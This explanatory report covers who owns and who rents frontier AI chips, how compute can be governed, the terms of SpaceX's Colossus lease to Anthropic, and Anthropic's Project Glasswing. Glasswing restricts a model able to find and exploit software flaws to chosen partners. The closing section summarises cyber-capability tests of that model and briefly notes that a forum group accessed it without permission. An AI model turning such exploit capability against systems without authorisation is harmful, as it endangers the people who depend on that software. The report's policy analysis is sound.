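# Who controls frontier AI computing power, and who decides who sees security risks

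## Who owns AI chips, who uses them, and what follows for control

Frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, need very large numbers of specialised chips to build and run. A few technology companies own most of the world's supply of these chips. A few developers hold the models; some are divisions of the chip-owning companies, and others rent chips from them. The newest models can find and exploit flaws in software, so it matters for security who decides how people may use them and who learns what they can do before the public does. To test whether chip owners have the final say on both, this section first compares the companies that own the chips with the companies that use them. The two groups differ a good deal.

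### Chips, clusters and weights

An AI chip is a processor built to do huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, named after the graphics chips they descend from), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and an AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven. Developers link thousands of chips into a cluster so that the chips can work on one task. The cluster sits in a data centre with its own cooling and a very large power connection. "Compute" is the usual word for this processing power.

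A training run produces a file of numbers called weights. A model is a large network of simple mathematical functions, and its weights set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. During training, the cluster feeds the network examples, mostly text, compares its predictions with what came next, and adjusts the weights to make the predictions slightly better. Once the weights are good enough, anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, and copying the file costs almost nothing compared with producing it.

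Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5×10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. Running continuously at that rate, one H100 would take about 8,000 years to train Grok 4, and 100,000 of them would take about a month. Real training runs fall short of this peak, so they need more chips or more time. Developers also use much of their research compute on experiments before the final run.

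Developers accept the cost because adding compute has produced better models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reviews the evidence on scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls smoothly as its developer increases compute, data and model size. The paper adds that these laws forecast overall error well but do not reliably predict when a model will acquire a particular skill. This matters for security because nobody can tell from a count of chips whether the finished model will be able to break into a computer.

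Running one copy of a finished model (inference) takes much less computing power than training it. Sastry and colleagues guessed in 2024 that a single copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips. But a popular product needs many copies running at once. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, serves around one billion users, and in 2025 it used about half its compute for inference and half for research and training.

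### Who owns the chips

Chips differ so much in speed that a plain count would mislead. Epoch AI converts every stock of chips into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s. Because the unit is based on chip specifications, two fleets with the same total in H100-equivalents can differ in how much useful work they do.

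Epoch AI estimates that, by this measure, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. The industry calls them hyperscalers, after the size of their data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share of Google, the largest owner, at about a quarter of the world total, or some 5 million H100-equivalents, almost 4 million of them from its own TPUs. Meta has about a tenth. All Chinese companies together held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

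No public register of AI chips exists, so these figures are estimates. Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each designer has sold, largely from reported revenue, and then divides them among buyers. Its *Methodology* explains how it does this for Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the total. Nvidia tells investors that about half of its data centre revenue comes from the biggest cloud companies. Financial analysts have estimated how much of that revenue comes from each company, and Epoch checks their estimates against what Microsoft and Meta report spending on buildings and equipment. Epoch assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. Those in-house chips help explain how five companies can own 71% of the total when they account for little more than half of Nvidia's data centre sales.

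Epoch gives each input a range, runs a simulation that draws from those ranges many times, and reports the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles. Its median for Google's fleet is 4.98 million H100-equivalents, with an interval from 4.25 to 5.85 million. One weakness is that most of the analysts' splits date from 2024, and Epoch had to extend them through a year in which Nvidia's shipments nearly tripled. Evidence on Oracle before 2025 is also thin. Epoch uses "owner" informally, counting chips as the technology company's even if outside investors hold part of the data centre through a joint venture or lenders have a claim on it as collateral. That simplification seems right for questions of control, since a lender does not decide who uses the chips.

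The newest figure for the five companies' share is 71%, but an earlier Epoch AI newsletter put it at about two-thirds, up from around 60%. A correction in Epoch AI's *Changelog* may account for much of the gap. Until 15 April 2026, the data counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other", which inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Reducing the total by 5% raises a two-thirds share to 70%. Two weeks after the correction, Epoch added its estimate of smuggled chips, which lowers the share slightly. The difference of three or four points between versions doesn't change who the large owners are.

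### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and since 2026 also from CoreWeave and SpaceX, which leases it all of the Colossus 1 cluster and part of Colossus 2. The parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs own enormous fleets of chips, but the labs have to share them with advertising systems, other products and, in Google's case, outside customers, including Anthropic.

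The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026), which estimates the computing power each of five leading laboratories was using at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (median, H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
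| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | its own parent company |

Of the three largest estimates, OpenAI's is the best founded, because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts that capacity into a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases of cloud capacity mirror the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). The result is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.64 million calculated separately from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion.

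Epoch's estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic, its competitor, had about 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch multiplies a range around that figure by about 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Reported cloud spending doesn't fit the memo well, because Anthropic spent about 42% as much as OpenAI in 2025, while the memo implies it had around three-quarters as much power. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the difference. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana alone held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total near a million is at least plausible.

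Epoch estimates Google DeepMind's compute at 1.58 million H100-equivalents. It starts with the 4.98 million that Google owns, assumes 69% of them are installed and running, and allots 46% of those to DeepMind, though DeepMind's share could be anywhere from 32% to 67%. Epoch calls its equivalent guess for Meta "pretty rough" and "vibe-sy". Nobody outside the companies can say whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute at the end of 2025.

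The five medians add up to 6.1 million. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but chips take weeks or months to install. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. With 16 million in operation, the five laboratories used 38% of the world's working compute. Their share would be just over half with 12 million, but a longer delay would also lower the estimates for DeepMind and Meta, which Epoch derives from chip ownership. In May, before the new explorer came out, Epoch concluded that the five together probably used less than half, and the September figures are consistent with that. The rest goes to smaller developers, open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), the recommender systems behind social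 media feeds, and work on images, biology and robotics.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google also sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through their own cloud services. In these services they operate the models as well as owning the chips, unlike a company that only rents chips out. Epoch AI notes that the developer may have no operational control over this capacity and so cannot move it to research. Including or excluding it changes the totals for the two developers by 10 to 25%.

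### How fast the share could grow

If two tenants come to fill most of the building, the landlords may find it harder to refuse them. Epoch AI offers what it calls a naïve illustration. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute, a little above the 18% that the September medians give against 16 million. Suppose also that their compute grows fourfold every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 a year:

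share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

After two and a half years that is 41%, and after five years 84%. About seven months later it would pass 100%, so the assumption cannot hold that long.

It could break early or late, because the result depends on the gap between two uncertain growth rates. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of world compute capacity over the past year at 2.6-fold, and the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Spending is only a rough proxy for capacity, partly because each dollar buys more compute every year, but these figures show how much the result can vary.

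| Growth of the two developers, per year | Growth of the world total, per year | Share after 2.5 years | Share after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 41% | 84% |
| 4× | 2.6× | 59% | over 100%, so impossible |
| 3× | 2.6× | 29% | 41% |

There are several reasons to doubt the first row as a forecast. It extrapolates five years ahead from two years of data. It implies that the world's stock will grow 243-fold, to nearly 4 billion H100-equivalents, yet annual spending on AI chips and data centres is already close to $1 trillion and takes up most of the operating profit of the companies paying for it. Once the two developers have absorbed most of the spare capacity, their computing power can grow only as fast as the industry can add more, and Epoch estimates that fourfold growth from there would require that spending to more than double every year. OpenAI's internal forecast implies that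 its electrical capacity will grow more slowly through 2027 than it did before. Google and Meta also own chips that the two developers would need, and want them for their own laboratories.

The direction is more believable than the numbers. Epoch's evidence suggests that both developers have been growing faster than the industry, so their share of use is probably rising. But unless they start buying chips on a large scale, which both have reportedly considered, even a developer that used most of the world's data-centre capacity would be renting it rather than owning it.

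### Why compute looks governable

The fullest statement of the idea that chips offer a way to control AI is a 2024 paper by Sastry and eighteen co-authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. AI development needs data, algorithms and compute, and it produces trained models. The paper starts from the fact that chips are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and models are information that people can copy and share at almost no cost. It identifies four properties of compute that the other ingredients lack or have to a lesser degree.

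Large computing clusters are hard to hide from satellites or the electricity company. They fill buildings the size of football fields and use a lot of power. A large cluster used to draw dozens of megawatts, but by late 2025 Amazon's campus for Anthropic had passed 600. A photograph of a data centre does not show which models run on its machines, however. To find that out, the owner would have to monitor its customers' work, which would reduce their privacy. Detection from public sources is also far from complete. Early in 2026, Epoch AI's survey of large data centres still covered only a minority of the world's estimated stock.

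Computing power is excludable, and this property affects its owners' power most directly. To use a chip, a person must have it or rent it from someone who does, and whoever has it can cut off a renter's access. While one customer occupies a chip, no one else can use it. Access to a published algorithm can't be cut off this way, because removing the original leaves every copy in place.

Computing power can be measured by counting chips and looking up their speeds, whereas there is no comparable measure for the talent of a research team. Epoch's estimates have wide intervals, such as 1.0 to 2.5 million for DeepMind, because companies keep some of the relevant information private. Google knows how many chips it gives DeepMind, and a government with the power to demand reports could know too.

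AI chips depend on a small number of suppliers. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and three companies make most of the fast memory the chips require. A government with influence over any of these firms can affect supply everywhere, which is how export controls on chips work.

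The paper argues that these properties could let a policymaker see who is developing advanced AI, steer resources towards some projects and away from others, and enforce rules by withholding chips. "Policymaker" here includes decision-makers at AI companies. The paper also acknowledges that better algorithms reduce the compute a given capability requires, that a narrow model for a dangerous purpose may need little compute, and that tight control over chips could itself concentrate power in a few hands.

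The most important limit on compute as a means of control here is that a finished model needs far less of it to run than to train. Training a frontier model takes a cluster that few can build and none can easily conceal. But if a developer publishes the weights, or a thief copies them, the model can run on a small number of chips in places no regulator is watching. The case for controlling compute is therefore strong for the making of frontier models but much weaker for their use, which includes searching software for exploitable flaws. While the developer keeps the weights to itself, controlling compute can also control use, because everyone who wants the model has to go through machines the developer rents or a cloud service it has licensed.

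### Four questions about control

Even where the weights are secure, owning the chips gives only crude control over how a model is used. Amazon could in principle disconnect Anthropic, subject to their contract, but that would stop all of Anthropic's work on those machines, harmless and dangerous alike. Being able to disconnect Anthropic also does not let Amazon see which of Anthropic's customers is looking for flaws in a bank's software. Ownership of the machines is therefore only the first of four things to establish about any arrangement for controlling a frontier model, whether a company, a government or several parties set it up.

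The owner of AI chips can refuse a customer, end a lease when its terms allow, or give priority to its own laboratory. How much control this gives the owner depends on whether the customer can rent computing power elsewhere, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both spread their business across several providers.

Whoever holds a model's weights can move the model to other chips, alter it, or withdraw it from service. For a closed model, the holder is normally the developer. The developer has less control when a cloud company runs the model in its own service, and once the weights are public, anyone can hold a copy.

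A developer usually decides which people and organisations may use the models in its own products, for what, and with which safeguards switched on. It can limit a risky model to a short list of trusted partners, even when compute is plentiful. A government can also forbid a sale or ask to examine a model before release.

The people who test a model or study what it has done, most often the developer's own staff, are the first to see the risk findings and have to decide whom to tell. These findings include safety test results, incident reports, and software flaws the model has already discovered, which are valuable to attackers until someone repairs them. None of this can be learned from a data centre's electricity use.

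## SpaceX's lease of the Colossus clusters to Anthropic

In May 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, began renting an entire AI cluster to Anthropic, a competitor of its own AI division. Both companies were preparing to go public that year, so they had to describe the lease to investors. Outsiders can work out from the filings fairly precisely when SpaceX is allowed to take back the cluster Anthropic depends on.

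### How the terms changed

xAI built Colossus 1 in Memphis in 2024 to train its Grok models. By spring 2026 xAI had become part of SpaceX and had moved its training to the larger Colossus 2. Grok had too few users to fill the older site, as Roytburg reported in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (2026). There were technical reasons for renting it out too. SpaceX had run into slow connections and mismatched chips when it tried to link the site to its other data centres, according to Bloomberg reporting that Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, summarised.

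Anthropic had been rationing access to its Claude models, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. On 6 May, Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would use all of Colossus 1, which has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. The same day, it doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, for most paying subscribers. The announcement did not give a price or an end date for the deal.

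SpaceX disclosed the terms two weeks later, in the prospectus for its share sale. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the passage on his blog. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026, for capacity in both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the three-year total, but the notice clause means that far less is guaranteed.

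In late May, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had agreed to a 180-day lease, with 90 days' notice on either side after that, and that SpaceX had asked for the short term. He promised Anthropic a reasonable way out but added that SpaceX might need the chips back if compute became very scarce, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. SpaceX then amended its prospectus to say that neither side could give notice during the first three months. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reports the change alongside Musk's posts. Taken literally, Musk's words would have given Anthropic 270 days, but he may have meant only the three months plus 90 days' notice, which comes to about 180 days.

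SpaceX never published the contracts. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked whether it should, SpaceX's lawyers replied on 1 June that the business did not depend on the contracts. They wrote that if Anthropic left, SpaceX could easily pass the capacity to other customers, because frontier compute was in short supply, or use it for its own models. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article comparing the two companies' filings, quotes the letter.

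The two companies then amended their agreements several times, and the terms had changed a good deal by the time Anthropic described them in its own registration statement of 26 October.

| Date in 2026 | Who described the terms | Monthly fee | First date for giving notice | Earliest end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | SpaceX, prospectus | $1.25 billion | No initial period mentioned | 90 days after notice |
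| Late May | Musk, on X | Not mentioned | After 180 days | About nine months in, taken literally |
| June | SpaceX, amended prospectus | $1.25 billion | About August 2026 | Early November 2026 |
| 26 October | Anthropic, registration statement | About $3.1 billion at full delivery, expected in December | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other | Early April and late May 2027 |

Anthropic put the maximum total at $120.5 billion, over terms running into 2029. In exchange for about two and a half times the rent, SpaceX gave up the right to give notice before January 2027. From then on, it can start taking capacity back without giving a reason.

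### Musk's condition about harm

Musk also claimed in a post that SpaceX could reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity", a right that appears in none of these descriptions. Willison (2026), who preserved the post in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, remarked that Musk himself would presumably decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic. Roytburg noted that the formal announcement contained no such clause and that it was unclear whether the contract did.

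The terms described in the companies' later filings don't support Musk's claim. They let either party end the agreement by giving notice, and they don't mention harm. Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its registration statement, including financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chip designer Broadcom, but the inventory in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, includes no SpaceX agreement. A clause about harm could still exist, since a prospectus summary need not list every ground for ending a contract, but the only evidence for one so far is Musk's public statement.

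A harm clause would add little once the notice period opens, because SpaceX could then remove Anthropic for causing harm, for competing too well or for no stated reason, all by the same procedure. The clause would matter only before January, or if it allowed SpaceX to cut off the machines at once instead of waiting 90 days. SpaceX has given its investors a commercial reason for withdrawal. According to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026), SpaceX explained in its prospectus that the structure lets it earn money from unused capacity while keeping the option of moving that capacity to internal projects.

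Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed in May, gave the deal an 80% chance of surviving two years. He was more concerned about Musk's habit of changing his mind than about the wording of the contract.

### What a withdrawal would cost each side

Anthropic quickly came to rely on this capacity. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic received $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, and that its total compute and infrastructure expense was $9.9 billion. Anthropic did not name the supplier. SpaceX reported $5.03 billion of revenue in the same quarter from an unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. If the two sums are for the same machines, SpaceX received about half of what Anthropic spent on computing that quarter.

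SpaceX's share of Anthropic's actual capacity would have been less than half. Anthropic told investors that short-term compute costs significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. The higher cost is also why Cape Fear Advisors thinks Anthropic would drop the SpaceX lease first as cheaper capacity arrives. The notice clause lets Anthropic, as well as SpaceX, end the lease.

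SpaceX also has a lot to lose. The unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, this share would be just under half if the rest of SpaceX's revenue stayed the same. Udinmwen reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026) that by November SpaceX was making more than half its money from renting compute to those two companies. It has other tenants, such as the developer Reflection AI, which agreed to pay $150 million a month, according to Constantin's *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (2026). But SpaceX is also building much more capacity that it will need to fill, so it has reason to keep its largest customer. Musk expects at least 13 gigawatts to be running by the end of 2027 and has suggested that Anthropic might want another 10, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*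 (2026).

How much this restrains SpaceX depends on the market for chips. In a shortage, SpaceX could easily find other customers, as its lawyers told the regulator, while Anthropic would struggle to find new machines. In a glut, ending the lease would hurt SpaceX badly and Anthropic hardly at all. A threat to end the lease is therefore strongest when compute is scarce, which is also when Musk said he might want it back.

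### Amazon and Google as suppliers, investors and rivals

Anthropic's older suppliers have more ways to influence it. When it announced the Colossus deal, Anthropic listed an agreement with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts, with nearly 1 gigawatt due by the end of 2026, and another with Google and Broadcom for 5 gigawatts starting in 2027. Microsoft was to supply $30 billion of cloud capacity. All three cloud companies also sell their own AI products, hold large investments in Anthropic and buy its models. According to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), Anthropic described these relationships to investors as "multifaceted and complex" and warned that the suppliers might put their own computing needs first.

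Amazon and Google are in one respect harder to replace than SpaceX. Colossus uses Nvidia GPUs, which many companies rent out, whereas software tuned for Amazon's Trainium chips or Google's TPUs needs work before it runs well on another kind of chip. Anthropic has spent years building a system that distributes its work across Trainium, TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. This keeps costs down and lets Anthropic move at least some jobs when a supplier raises its price or runs short.

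A supplier that has invested in Anthropic would reduce the value of its own stake in Anthropic by cutting off the company's computing. As far as the public record shows, SpaceX has no comparable reason to hold back; Fortune (2026) did not name it among Anthropic's main backers. The suppliers' money also comes with conditions. Rijo found in the exhibits that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. Amazon's funding depends partly on how much capacity comes into use. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for chip rent. The notes carry 9% interest, rising to 13% for notes issued while Anthropic is in breach.

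None of this gives the suppliers much say in how Anthropic runs its models. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares without ordinary voting rights, held mainly by "strategic business partners", a phrase that fits the cloud companies. The founders' company was to hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the board. Amazon or Google could raise Anthropic's costs, but they don't have the votes to decide which customers may use Claude.

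### Why many suppliers and long contracts weaken one owner's hold

A supplier can demand only as much as it would cost the customer to replace it. Adding suppliers lowers that cost, because the customer already has accounts, software and staff in place elsewhere. Long contracts also protect the customer, because a supplier that has promised capacity for ten years can't withhold it during that time without breaking the contract.

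Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud purchases, including at least $389.9 billion with Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceX's AI division and Microsoft, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Some of its contracts last up to 20 years. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* judged that having several suppliers gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller laboratory would have, but added that contracted capacity may not yet have power and permits.

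The long contract protects Anthropic from losing the chips in a shortage, but Anthropic owes much of the money even if demand falls and it no longer needs them. Its own customers can mostly reduce their use or leave at short notice.

The new capacity may also come too late to replace Colossus. In November Anthropic put its commitments of all kinds at about $895.4 billion. Of that, $213.8 billion still depended on conditions such as a supplier's financing or permits, or was subject to termination rights. Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion of this $213.8 billion before October 2027. Cape Fear Advisors points out that SpaceX can give notice months before most of this capacity is due. SpaceX may therefore have more leverage for part of 2027 than the size of Anthropic's other contracts suggests.

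Anthropic is also trying to depend less on competitors. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land, power and buildings and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the chips. Forlini puts the payments at $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic would remain a tenant, but these partners would have less reason than a competitor to want the chips for a rival model.

### What a compute provider can see

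A compute provider knows, without opening a tenant's files, who signed the contract and who pays, how many chips the tenant has and for how long, how much power they draw, and how much data moves between them and out of the building. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers can use such non-confidential information, most of which they already have, to tell whether a large job is training or inference and how much computing it has used. In a training run, the chips work in step for weeks and exchange data constantly, whereas chips running inference answer users' requests in smaller, separate groups, and their load rises and falls with the time of day.

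The amount of computing comes from a simple product:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. The formula gives about 1 × 10²⁶ operations for 100,000 H100s running for 30 days at 40% of that speed. The provider knows the number of chips, their peak speed and the length of the job, and can estimate from power use what percentage of peak speed the chips reach. It can therefore estimate the total roughly, but well enough to distinguish a frontier training run from a small one.

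SpaceX cannot tell from such data what the work is for. On a leased cluster, the tenant usually installs its own software and can encrypt what passes in and out, so a SpaceX engineer could see that Colossus 1 was answering requests but not what they were or who had sent them. The owner has physical possession of the machines and might try to extract data or even model weights from them. To prevent that, a tenant relies on contract terms, its own security and hardware encryption. SpaceX's limited view also makes Musk's condition about harm difficult to apply, since SpaceX would probably hear of any harm from the news, a victim or Anthropic.

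Amazon, Google and Microsoft are better placed when they sell Claude through their own cloud services, because they hold the customer's account and the requests arrive on systems they operate. They can refuse one customer without affecting others, though how much of the content they may read depends on their contracts and how the service is designed.

### Using providers to enforce public rules

Heim and colleagues propose that governments use compute providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks, which must know their customers and report suspicious payments. Providers would secure their data centres against model theft and keep records of customers who use large amounts of compute. They would check whether customers' activity complied with the law, and limit or end service to those who broke it.

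Under this scheme, a regulator applying published rules would decide when a developer loses access to computing power. That is much better than relying on the provider's private view of what harms humanity, at least if the developer can appeal. The provider would carry out the regulator's decision and have less freedom to act on its rivalry with the developer.

The Colossus case illustrates a privacy objection to requiring computing providers to collect more information about their customers. The largest providers compete with the developers they would be watching, and Anthropic already warns investors that its suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs that could help them compete. The requirement would give providers more of that insight and would also let a government follow the work of every large customer. Heim and colleagues answer that providers can rely on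 technical data about large workloads without examining the content. That seems a reasonable compromise for overseeing training, but it means giving up on detecting misuse of a finished model, because only the content would show it.

Customers could also evade the checks. A developer might divide a training run among several providers so that none of them sees its full size, rent through shell companies, or move to a country without such rules. Heim and colleagues therefore consider international agreement essential. Dividing a training run makes it less efficient because the sites must keep exchanging data, but inference is much easier to divide because separate copies of a model can work independently. When Google trains a model on its own chips, it would also be responsible for checking itself.

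The United States has tried to introduce part of this scheme. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department, through Executive Order 13984, to write rules requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, because foreign hackers were using rented American servers. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a requirement that these companies report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could assist cyberattacks. Until the department set a better test, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a sufficiently large and fast cluster. The 30-day run calculated above uses roughly that many operations.

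The department published a proposed rule in January 2024. It would have required cloud companies to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, verify their identities, and certify the companies' own procedures every year. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order but left the 2021 order in force. By the end of 2025 the department had not issued a final rule, so cloud companies did not yet have a general duty to identify foreign customers.

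Even as proposed, the rule would have had little effect on a case like Colossus. Anthropic is an American company, so SpaceX would have had no foreign customer to identify or report. The rule also would not have required SpaceX to find out who was using Claude, because it covered people who rent machines, and most people who use a frontier model don't.

### How far the power to withdraw reaches

If SpaceX gave notice in January 2027, Anthropic would have until early April to replace the capacity it leases under the first agreement. Otherwise, it would have to serve fewer requests. It could lose customers and revenue, and its research might be delayed if it had to move other chips to inference. The Colossus lease supports a weaker claim than that of Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google Cloud, who told Roytburg that whoever controls the data centre "really does control the application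 of artificial intelligence right now".

But Anthropic would decide whose service to reduce. It said in May that Colossus 1 would directly improve service for Pro and Max subscribers, so losing the cluster might only bring back tighter limits for them. Anthropic would still have the weights and could run the same models on chips from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A risky model offered only to selected organisations would be among the easiest to keep running. Sastry and colleagues guessed in 2024 that one copy of a model needs a few dozen chips, so a hundred copies would need several thousand. Even if a current model needed ten times as many, that would be a small part of the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Anthropic was already using at the end of 2025, before the Colossus deal.

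SpaceX could try to use its control over computing capacity to bargain for influence over how Anthropic uses it. For example, it might offer to leave the machines running if Anthropic dropped a customer or tightened a safeguard. There is no public evidence that it has done so. Such a demand would be most effective during a shortage, and less so as Anthropic's other contracts began to deliver capacity. Anthropic would find it much harder to resist if the main cloud companies made the demand together, or if a government with authority over all of them did, because it would then have few places left to run its models.

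## Project Glasswing: a developer chooses who may use a hacking-capable model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. The company said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It let about 50 organisations use the model so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic chose these organisations itself, and they included the cloud companies that rent it chips.

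### The partners and how Anthropic chose them

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the programme, lists eleven launch partners. Three run large cloud services (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four make chips or devices (Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia), and two sell security software (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks). The others are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other, unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. It chose partners for the software they maintain, reasoning that a fix to a widely used operating system or browser protects everyone who installs the update. Partners could search their own code and the open-source code they relied on for security flaws, and stage mock attacks on their own systems.

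Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to cover this work and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. After the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 for every million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. They could use the model through Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They never received its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off any partner's access.

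On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a more definite standard than the April announcement. Partners had to be organisations for which a successful attack on their code would be potentially catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. Anthropic did not explain in either announcement how it ranked the candidates or how an organisation it turned down could appeal.

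An access list restricts who can use a model only if the accounts on it are secure. On launch day, a small group in a private online forum got into Mythos without permission, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*.

### What the model could do

To break into a computer through a software flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw, which may be one missing check in millions of lines of code. The attacker then has to build an exploit, a program or input that uses the flaw to crash the machine, steal data or take control. Anthropic claimed a large improvement on both tasks.

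*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers tested the company's model. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report. Many copies worked at once, each starting from a different file, and another copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and interesting.

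The largest gain was in exploitation. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had found flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview built 181 working exploits. In another test, the researchers ran the models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash from 1 to 5, where 5 means control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully updated programs. The searches were also cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings.

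*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks that take many steps.

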